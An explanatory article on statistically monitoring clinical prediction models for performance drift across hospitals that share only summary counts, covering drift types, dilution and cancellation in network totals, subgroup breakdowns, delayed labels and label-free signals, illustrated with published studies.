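# Detecting performance drift across different sites without pooling their data

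## One model, many sites, and records that cannot be pooled

A predictive model in medicine is a program that uses facts from a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition or will soon develop it. Usually, the model flags every patient whose estimate is above a threshold, and a nurse or doctor then reviews those patients. Developers test a model before hospitals rely on it, but patients, equipment and medical practice keep changing afterwards. Performance drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model predicts, usually for the worse. To detect it, someone has to keep comparing predictions with what happened to the patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare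 tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for doing this.

Detecting drift gets harder when many organisations use the same model but cannot share their records with each other. Suppose ten hospitals use one model to detect a serious condition. A coordinator monitors the whole network but sees only summaries from each hospital, such as how many patients the model flagged and how many it missed. Every month, each hospital treats 100 patients who have the condition, and the model misses 20 of them. The hospitals also track five subgroups of patients who share a trait, such as an age band or kidney disease. Each subgroup has 10 patients with the condition per hospital per month. Then, at one hospital or in one subgroup, the model starts to miss 40% of patients with the condition instead of 20%. The coordinator should find out soon, without frequent false alarms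 and without seeing any individual patient's records.

This network is imaginary and its numbers are round for the sake of easy arithmetic.

### Four measures from one table

The measures are easier to learn from a real model's table. ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between a limited and an extensive operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied it to 894 women and flagged everyone with an estimated risk of 10% or more.

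| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The miss rate is the other 20 of 434, or about 5%. (In the ten-hospital network, sensitivity starts at 80% and falls to 60%.) Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Sensitivity divides the 414 women by a column total and positive predictive value divides them by a row total, so the two can change independently.

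The other two measures are calculated from the risk estimates themselves, before any threshold is applied. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The crudest check compares the sum of the predicted risks with the number of cases. There were 434 cancers, 1.23 times the number expected from ADNEX, so its predicted risks added up to roughly 353. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The women in the table form 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher score in 91% of them.

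AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUC. No woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so sensitivity would be zero. Anyone who monitors AUC alone could miss a failure of that kind.

The same paper advises against judging a model by threshold-based summary scores, such as overall accuracy, because they ignore how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate needlessly. However, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), a scoping review of 39 sources, found that measures such as sensitivity and predictive values were the most common proposals for monitoring, mostly with little argument for the choice. The objection to these measures matters most when someone is choosing between models or thresholds. Once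 a hospital has settled on both, the number of sick patients the model misses each month is a direct count of one kind of harm, so it makes sense to track it, preferably alongside calibration.

### Where drift comes from

Statisticians sort the causes of performance drift by what changes and what stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses the standard scheme, in which there may be a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), or the chance of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X).

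A change in the patients, or covariate shift, alters P(X) but not the link between the model's inputs and the outcome. When COVID-19 reached the United States, hospitals cancelled planned surgery and the patients who remained were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through those weeks. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the rise varied much more among the smaller hospitals than among the larger ones. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is evidence that the model's inputs changed but not that its predictions got worse.

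Label shift is a change in how common a condition is. It alters P(Y), but patients with the condition look the same as before, as do those without it. The usual example is influenza in winter. Label shift affects some performance measures and not others, as the ADNEX table shows. Suppose that only 100 women in 1,000 had a malignant tumour, instead of nearly half, and that the model distinguished malignant from benign tumours as well as before. It would flag 95 of the 100 malignant tumours and, at the old rate of 164 in 460, about 321 of the 900 benign ones. Positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 23%, while sensitivity and AUC would stay the same.

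Concept drift is a change in the link between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, a new clinical guideline may redefine who counts as having a disease, so that two patients with identical test results get different diagnoses if one is seen before the guideline and the other after. The model can also cause concept drift. If its warnings lead to effective treatment, the predicted event no longer happens, and a good prediction looks like a false alarm.

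The data feed can also develop faults. If a laboratory starts to report blood glucose in different units, a normal reading of 100 arrives as 5.6, and a model built for the old units will score a healthy patient as having almost no blood sugar. Dolin and colleagues classify unit changes as covariate shift, which is mathematically correct because the inputs have changed. For monitoring, it is more useful to treat them separately, because the patients have not changed and the remedy is to repair the feed, not to retrain the model on faulty values.

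Real cases often mix these causes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to a median of 136. The medical center had begun to apply the model to a much broader population, which changed both the mix of patients and how often the outcome occurred. Among the kind of patients the model had served from the start, the number was 22, so it still worked almost as well for them as before.

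Drift can also appear in one performance measure and not in another. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, while actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% against an actual 2.8%, so the ratio of predicted to actual mortality had grown from about 1.4 to 2.7. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline. Kidney-injury models at US Veterans Affairs hospitals showed the same pattern.

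### Old differences and new changes

All of these things also vary between hospitals, and did before the model arrived. Heterogeneity means lasting differences between sites in patients, equipment, practice or recording. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. In that study, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUC at the specialist centres. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that one sepsis model had an AUC of 0.82 at one US health system and 0.92 at another. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) mentions some mundane reasons for such differences, such as hospitals using different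 codes from the same standard catalogue for equivalent laboratory tests, and doctors differing over when to order a test.

Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in time and space, so next year's patients at the same hospital are as much a new site as a hospital across the country. This definition works well for explaining why models fail. But a coordinator looking for drift needs to distinguish changes over time from lasting differences between hospitals, which are already known.

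Suppose the network's 20% miss rate is only an average. Hospital A has always missed 28%, because it sees unusually complicated patients, and hospital B has always missed 12%. Then B's rate doubles to 24%. If the coordinator raises an alarm whenever a hospital goes above 25%, A will trigger it in most months though nothing there has changed, while B usually won't, even though the model is now twice as likely to miss a sick patient there. Comparing each hospital with its own past solves this, but it won't reveal a model that was poor at a hospital from the first day, because the miss rate there will look steady. Hospitals should catch that problem by testing the model locally before it goes live.

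Even at a single hospital, a model's measured performance is noisy. Davis and colleagues also followed a model that predicts readmission, and for two and a half years the monthly ratio of actual to predicted readmissions varied without a trend. In the last year it may have begun to fall. If it did, we cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the predictions were becoming too high or the hospital was getting better at keeping people well after discharge.

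### Why the records stay where they are

An analyst could investigate such questions directly if all the records were in one database, but the law is the most obvious obstacle to pooling them. *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm* names the US health privacy act, HIPAA, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as rules that often stop sites from sharing patient-level data unless they first remove whatever identifies the patient. Removing names and numbers does not always protect people well enough, and some studies need the details that would be removed. The newer European Health Data Space regulation sets similar limits. It entered into force in March 2025 and applies in stages from March 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es, says that health records reused under the regulation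 are generally anonymised, and that researchers whose projects justify more detail work in a secure environment from which they cannot download or copy anything.

Apart from legal limits, hospitals and insurers are reluctant to share records because they regard them as business assets and worry about uses they never approved. The FDA faced this reluctance when it built Sentinel, its system for checking the safety of medical products already on the market. According to *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, the agency chose contracts over formal rule-making and so had to persuade data holders to join, which led to a design that lets them keep control of their data. A slide from the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016) lists avoiding complex contracts between institutions among the design's advantages. Keeping data under the holder's control may still not be enough. *Empowering knowledge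 generation through international data network* describes a research network in which one private health insurer refused access even though its records would never have left the building.

Cost is a weaker reason to avoid pooling than it seems, because monitoring with or without pooling requires someone to translate every site's records into a common format, which is slow and expensive. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that each Sentinel partner converts its data to one common format so that the same program can run everywhere. A network that leaves records in place gains privacy and the consent of its members, but it still has to make "kidney disease" mean the same thing in ten hospitals.

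A site may usually share only a summary of its records. The simplest summary is the four counts in a two-by-two table. A hospital can also send a histogram of scores, which gives the number of patients in each band of predicted risk, or a test statistic, a single number that summarises the local evidence for a change. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners run standard queries behind their own firewalls and return summary results. If a question specifically needs person-level information, they send it without direct identifiers. *Development and implementation of a distributed data network* describes how state health departments in the American South have also analysed their confidential HIV registers in this way for a university partner.

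### The order of the work

Every step, from the first count to a decision about the model, has to rely on summaries of this kind. Experience with this process is limited. Only 9 of the 39 sources in the review by Andersen and colleagues reported a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. The sequence below starts with performance because hospital populations shift all the time, and a coordinator who looks first for changes in the data will investigate many harmless ones. Dolin and colleagues would instead test first for a change in the data, and test performance only if they found one.

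1. Measure. The network agrees on what counts as a decline, for instance a rise in the miss rate, and on what to watch while true outcomes are still unknown.
2. Compute. Each hospital runs the same program on its own records and sends out only the summary.
3. Set a baseline. Each hospital's own earlier results become the standard for its later ones.
4. Chart. Every month the new result goes onto a running plot, with a limit that triggers an alarm.
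5. Combine. The coordinator puts the ten hospitals' evidence together, since a decline too faint to see at any one of them may be plain across several.
6. Locate. After an alarm, the coordinator works out which hospital or subgroup it came from.
7. Investigate. People at that hospital, who can open the records, look for the cause, beginning with the data feed.
8. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so keeps the model running, repairs it, restricts its use or switches it off.

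## How a decline hides in network totals

The simplest figure for the coordinator to watch is how many of the network's 1,000 patients with the condition the model missed each month. In a normal month this is about 200, but it varies because the number of hard-to-spot patients varies by chance. The coordinator has to know how large these swings are to recognise an unusual month. If the model misses each patient with a probability of 20%, the standard deviation of the count, or the typical size of a chance swing, is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), which is about 12.6. About two months in three will then have between 187 and 213 misses.

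### Dilution

Suppose the model begins to miss 40% of patients with kidney disease, one of the five tracked subgroups, at all ten hospitals. The network treats 100 such patients a month, so the model now misses 40 of them instead of 20, and the network's monthly total of missed patients rises from 200 to 220. That is 1.6 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone produces a count at least that high in about one month in sixteen, so few coordinators would investigate.

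The decline is also hard to see at a single hospital, which has only 10 kidney patients a month. Misses among them go from 2 to 4, again a rise of 1.6 standard deviations. With so few patients the standard deviation is only a rough guide, but an exact calculation shows that four or more misses out of ten happen by chance in 12% of months. Adding up the kidney patients of all ten hospitals, and leaving out everyone else, makes the decline clear. Misses then go from 20 to 40 out of 100. The standard deviation of that count is 4, so the rise is 5.0 standard deviations, which chance almost never produces.

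A short formula explains these results. Suppose a count covers N patients, and the decline affects n of them. Misses rise by 0.2n, and the standard deviation is 0.4√N, so the rise in standard deviations is

n / (2√N).

A decline is easiest to detect in a count that covers everyone it affects and nobody else. The network total includes all 100 affected kidney patients, but also 900 other patients who add noise and no signal. Counting only one hospital's kidney patients removes that noise but leaves out 90 of the 100 people affected.

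Suppose instead that performance declines at only one hospital, but for all its patients. Its misses rise from 20 to 40 of 100, or 5.0 standard deviations, which its own chart shows at once. The network total is again 220. Adding up the misses among kidney patients across the network doesn't help here, because that count rises only from 20 to 22.

A decline is hardest to detect when it affects only the kidney patients at one hospital. Suppose the model goes from missing 2 of 10 such patients a month to missing 4. The hospital's total misses rise from 20 to 22 and the network's from 200 to 202, and no monthly figure shows the decline. The hospital needs ten months to treat 100 kidney patients, and by then the model has missed 20 people it would have flagged before the decline. Charts that add up evidence from month to month can raise an alarm sooner, but they can't make up for the small number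 of patients.

Simulations show the same pattern. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) trained a simple model on artificial loan applications, then gradually changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen subgroup. They tested four standard drift detectors. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, and none was satisfactory when it was much smaller. In one example, accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup with 2% of the data, while overall accuracy dropped by about 2%. A hospital network should not rely on the 10% mark, because each simulated run contained 200,000 outcomes, and the ten hospitals would need more than 16 years to treat that many patients with the condition.

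Cases are also spread less evenly across real networks than across the imaginary one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a sepsis model silently for five and a half months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. The two smallest hospitals had 102 of the system's 5,832 sepsis cases. If the model had missed all 102, sensitivity for the whole system would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

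Poor performance on a small group of patients can be just as easy to overlook in a large hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. These percentages imply that cervical fractures were an eighth of the total but more than half of the misses. Because this was a single test, it is evidence of a weakness, not a decline. But if a decline had led to the same results, the overall figure would still have been 98.1%.

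### When the mix of patients changes

The total can also move in the wrong direction, unlike in the cases above. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 500 patients with the condition over some period. The model detects 90% of them at A and 70% at B, or 800 of 1,000 overall. Later, A has 800 patients with the condition and B has 200, and the model detects a smaller percentage at both hospitals than before.

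| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 450 of 500 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Later | 696 of 800 (87%) | 134 of 200 (67%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |

Sensitivity fell by three points at each hospital but rose by three points overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

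A reversal requires a performance gap between the hospitals and a change in their shares of patients. Here the gap is 20 points, and A's share grew by 30 points. That shift raised the total by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, which more than offset the 3-point fall. If the shares had stayed at half each, the total would have dropped to 77%.

The encyclopedia cites simulations in which full reversals occurred at most 3% of the time, though it doubts that their assumptions fit real data. Even so, the low rate offers little reassurance for monitoring, because a decline can disappear from the total without a reversal. If A's share had grown only to 65%, the total would have been exactly 80%, and the coordinator would have seen no change.

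Large gaps between hospitals do occur in practice. When Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model at four US health systems, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A single threshold would have caught quite different shares of sepsis cases at each system.

The coordinator can hold the shares fixed by averaging the hospitals' current sensitivities with the earlier patient numbers as weights, which gives 77% in the example. Another option is to give every hospital equal weight. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, discusses this choice for models that sort patients into several diagnoses and warns that averages weighted by class size can mask poor results in the smaller classes. With equal weights, however, a hospital with nine cases counts as much as one with nine hundred. Neither remedy helps if the mix of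 easy and difficult patients changes within a hospital.

AUC also depends on the mix, though less obviously. In the Mass General Brigham study, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because AUC compares every patient with sepsis to every patient without it, and in two thirds of all visits the emergency department sent the patient home. A very ill inpatient is easy to tell from someone with a sprained ankle. If more people with minor complaints came in, the overall AUC would probably rise, even if the model had become worse at ranking the patients who needed admission.

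A change in mix can also make performance appear to fall much more than it has, as happened with the suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt.

### Cancellation

Suppose misses at one hospital rise from 20 to 40, while at each of four others they fall from 20 to 15 because those hospitals repaired an old fault in their data feeds. The network total stays at 200. A drop of five misses at one hospital is only 1.25 standard deviations, so nobody is likely to notice the improvements either.

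A diluted decline leaves a small excess in the total every month, which becomes unmistakable after enough months. When gains at some sites cancel out losses at others, no excess accumulates, so the coordinator could watch the total for years without detecting the decline.

Dolin and colleagues propose a test that could detect such a change. It checks whether the combined pattern of patients' characteristics and correct predictions has changed, rather than tracking average performance, so it can flag a model that gets worse for some patients while the average holds steady. However, it can also flag a change when only the patients have changed. Dolin and colleagues list finding the subgroup responsible as an open problem.

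The gap in performance between two groups, which hospitals concerned about fairness sometimes track, can also mislead. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 at US Veterans Affairs hospitals and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, so the gap between the sexes narrowed, and anyone tracking only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

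The same study found that accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. It also tested recalibrating the model whenever calibration across the whole population slipped, which improved performance in both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened between them. So a network that relies on totals may miss a decline in one group, or wrongly conclude that it has fixed one.

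### Cases that sites count differently

Adding up the hospitals' missed cases makes sense only if the hospitals define the condition the same way. Sepsis has several official definitions, and Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same model scores.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
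| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

If a hospital with similar patients switched from the first definition to the second, it would lose a third of its cases and its AUC would drop by 0.04, even with the same model and patients. Switching to SEP-1 would raise the AUC by 0.05, enough to hide a real decline. The choice of definition also affects how much a hospital counts in the total, because the broadest definition produces more than twice as many cases as the narrowest.

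Hospitals that agree on a definition can still exclude different patients from the calculation. The sepsis model's developer advises users to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These were 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at another. The model gave no usable warning for these patients, but they are not counted as misses. If a hospital's laboratory became slower, more patients would be excluded, and measured sensitivity could hold steady while the model helped fewer people. Each hospital should report how many cases it excluded alongside how many the model missed.

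### Subgroups concentrated at a few sites

The imaginary network spreads its kidney patients evenly. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, Black patients accounted for 5% of hospital visits at Oregon Health & Science University and 66% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of 1,824 sepsis cases among Black patients, 1,074 were at Emory and 53 in Oregon, even though Emory supplied two months of data and Oregon seventeen. A combined figure for Black patients would mostly describe Emory. (The researchers did check performance by race at each site and found no major disparity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would lead one to expect.)

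When a few hospitals treat most of a subgroup, it is also hard to tell a problem with the subgroup from a problem with the hospitals. Suppose two hospitals in the imaginary network treated 45 kidney patients a month each, and the other eight shared the remaining 10. If a fault in the data feed doubled the miss rate for everyone at those two hospitals, misses among the network's kidney patients would rise from 20 to 38, or by 4.5 standard deviations. This would look like a problem with kidney disease. To tell the difference, the coordinator has to compare kidney patients with other patients at the same two hospitals. If misses have doubled in both groups, the cause is probably at the hospitals.

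Even this comparison may fail when sites are small. The 102 sepsis cases at the two smallest Mass General Brigham hospitals average about nine per hospital per month, and each subgroup would have fewer.

### Four breakdowns to fix in advance

An analyst with pooled records can split them by a new trait in minutes. Without pooling, ten hospitals have to run another program for each new split, and may need another round of approvals, so it helps to choose the splits early. Choosing early also guards against chance findings, because anyone who tries enough splits after an odd month will find one that looks alarming.

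The basic set covers the total, each hospital, each subgroup across all hospitals, and each subgroup at each hospital. Each hospital reports only 12 numbers a month: how many patients had the condition and how many of those the model missed, for all patients and for each of the five subgroups. The coordinator gets miss counts for the 10 hospitals and for the 50 subgroups at single hospitals, then adds them across hospitals to get the total and the 5 subgroup counts. The table gives the expected rise in misses after one month, in standard deviations.

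| What declines | Total | By hospital | By subgroup across hospitals | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients everywhere, miss rate 20% to 23% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All patients at one hospital, 20% to 40% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| One subgroup at every hospital, 20% to 40% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| One subgroup at one hospital, 20% to 40% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The total is still worth keeping because it can reveal a slight decline across all hospitals (top row), for instance after the developer changes the model, that is too small to detect at any one of them. In the hospital counts, a gain at one hospital can't hide a loss at another, but a change in the mix of patients within a hospital can still distort its count. The subgroup counts combine patients who are rare at each site, though a gain at one hospital can still offset a loss at another.

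Only the finest breakdown isolates a decline in one subgroup at one hospital, and it does so slowly. It works poorly as a monthly alarm because about six of the 50 counts will show four or more misses in a normal month. It is mainly useful for building up evidence over a longer period and for helping to locate a problem already seen in another count.

A network can break down performance by subgroup without moving records. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* tested a score that predicts death among intensive care patients, using registries that kept their own data. The researchers chose the subgroups in advance and combined each subgroup's results across sites. The AUC was lowest, at 0.70, among patients on invasive ventilation. This evaluation was done once, but a network could repeat the calculation every month.

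Choosing which subgroups to monitor is harder. Ha (2022), in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, points out that the number of possible subgroups multiplies with every trait. Five age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups and the presence or absence of kidney disease make 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 80 combinations, so a hospital with 100 relevant patients a month would average about one in each. Dolin and colleagues suggest setting a minimum subgroup size in advance on clinical grounds. Even with national data, Davis and colleagues could compare only Black and White patients each quarter because they had too few patients of other races. Ten hospitals can probably monitor at most a handful of broad subgroups well, chosen because doctors have a reason to expect trouble there.

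Some failures follow a trait that nobody records. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and found that many were patients without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test already had a drain. None of the four breakdowns would have exposed this, because the dataset's labels did not include drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) both treat such gaps in the records as a general problem in medical imaging.

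Software can help with the search, but not reliably. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group similar images, and on the chest X-rays it produced one group with many errors and few drains. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the types of case the model found difficult. The method in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* finds the patients for whom a model does worst and describes them, but only using traits that its users have listed. It therefore makes sense for a clinician at each hospital to read a sample of the missed cases from time to time. If several hospitals notice the same kind of patient, the network can start recording the trait and add it to the list of subgroups.

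## Choosing what to measure when outcomes arrive late

To count the patients a model missed, a hospital has to know which patients had the condition, and it often finds out late. A label is the true outcome used to check a prediction. A laboratory may supply one within hours, but a hospital must wait six months to check a model's predictions of patients' risk of dying within six months. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends monitoring sensitivity and positive predictive value, but treats long prediction windows and manually produced labels as special cases.

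Suppose the ten hospitals need 90 days to confirm each outcome, and the miss rate at one of them doubles on 1 January, so that the model misses 20 more patients a month there than before. The January figures are complete at about the end of April, by which time the model has missed 80 additional patients. If labels had arrived at once, the increase would have been visible at the end of January, after 20 additional misses.

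The coordinator can shorten the wait by tracking signals that need no labels, such as the number of alerts. These are faster and cheaper to collect than direct measures of performance, but they can change when performance hasn't and can miss real drift.

### A decline that only some measures show

Direct measures can also disagree, even when all the labels have arrived. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The study took scores from each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked outcomes the following March, yielding 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Patients in the top 10% of scores counted as high-risk.

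| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of veterans without the outcome whom the model flagged | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.76% | 2.97% |

The small rise in the second row amounts to an estimated 18,288 extra false positives. Someone who tracked only sensitivity or accuracy would have missed the clear decline in positive predictive value.

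The last row explains most of this. Positive predictive value follows from three other numbers:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × outcome rate ÷ share flagged.

The share flagged was always 10%, and sensitivity barely changed, but the outcome rate fell by a fifth. That fall alone would have lowered positive predictive value from 18.3% to 14.5%, close to the actual 14.3%. The model found about the same share of the veterans who had the outcome, but there were fewer of them, so more of those it flagged were false positives. Accuracy didn't change because false positives rose by 0.4% of all veterans and missed cases fell by the same amount.

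Whether this counts as a decline depends on who uses the list. A nurse who phones everyone on it now makes seven calls to find one true case, up from five or six, but a veteran who is about to need hospital care is as likely to be on the list as before. A shorter list would improve the nurse's yield but reduce sensitivity.

However, calibration got worse. The average predicted risk was 3.7% at both the start and the end of the study, but by the end the model predicted about 25% more events than occurred. Kolla and colleagues found that the AUC was stable but that calibration had drifted among the patients with the highest predicted risks, whose predictions matter most for decisions.

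The change in sensitivity also depends on the starting year. Sensitivity fell by 2.2 points from 50.2% in the year after the 2019 scores, although the confidence interval for that change includes zero. Compared with 2016, it hardly changed. Kolla and colleagues connect the most pronounced changes with the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably explains little of the largest yearly fall in positive predictive value, from about 18% to 16%. That fall came with the scores from December 2019, and their 90-day window closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached most American hospitals.

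The change also affected a quality measure that several Veterans Affairs offices use, the share of high-risk veterans who get a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who got a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

### Signals that need no labels

A hospital can check the model's inputs on the day they arrive. *Validation is not enough* tracked missing inputs, late data and unavailable variables as signs that hospital workflow had changed. Input checks are the best way to catch a faulty data feed, such as one that switches units. But inputs also change for harmless reasons. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that statistical tests on inputs don't account for the model's performance, so they can lead to needless retraining.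 These tests also miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

The distribution of scores is almost as quick to check. It reflects only the inputs the model uses, so some irrelevant changes don't affect it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier work that used changes in a model's predictions to detect changes in how hospitals acquire images. But scores can hold steady while outcomes change, as the average score did in the Veterans Affairs study.

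Alert rates are even easier to collect, and they matter in themselves because staff have to answer the alerts. But they can rise without any loss of accuracy, as may have happened with sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. They can also stay the same when accuracy falls. The Care Assessment Needs score, for example, always flags the top 10%, so its alert rate cannot change.

Even without such a rule, alert rates are a weak sign of missed patients. Suppose each hospital in the imaginary network admits 2,000 patients a month and the model flags 280 of them, 80 with the condition and 200 without. If the miss rate doubles, the model flags 60 patients with the condition instead of 80. Alerts fall from 280 to 260, or 1.3 standard deviations, while the count of missed patients rises by 5.0 standard deviations. The 200 false alarms add noise but no information about the misses. Over four months, the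 fall in alerts would reach 2.6 standard deviations, at about the time the first month's labels were complete.

Clinicians' agreement with the model is another possible signal. A hospital can record how often clinicians act on an alert and how often they treat someone the model didn't flag. These figures are available within days, and they may reveal a new guideline that clinicians know about but the model doesn't take into account. But agreement depends on trust as well as accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites research on a sepsis alert in which clinicians' willingness to respond depended on their earlier experience with it. Clinicians who trust a model too much will agree with its mistakes, and those tired of alerts may dismiss correct ones.

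Other models can stand in for the clinicians. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief, describes a system that compares a commercial detector of brain bleeds with five independent models. If they disagree, the radiologist knows to examine the scan more carefully. This works without access to the commercial product's internals, but all six models could make the same mistake, especially if their developers trained them on similar scans.

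### Whether early signals track performance

Earlier research often used a drop in performance as the sign that the data had changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this approach on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model screened for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived, radiologists could clearly see changes in the images, but the model's average AUC hardly changed. A method that compared images and model outputs with those from earlier months, without labels, detected the change, though with a delay.

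Kore and colleagues also altered the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each comparison, the detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before it was detected. An increase in men had to reach 40%, and with 500 images the detector never picked it up. They note that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

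We can't tell from the flat AUC whether COVID-19 made the model less accurate. It may not have, in which case the detector had found a harmless change. But the AUC was an average over 14 findings, and in the artificial tests, performance on individual findings changed more than the averages did. The labels may also be wrong, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that automatic labels can become less accurate when the patient population changes.

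A coordinator would do better to ask whether the inputs change before performance does. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. For each year they trained models to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every other year as well. They grouped the years by how similar the patient data were and, separately, by how similar the models' results were. Both groupings split the period in two around the time American hospitals adopted a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes. Models did best on data from their own side of the split.

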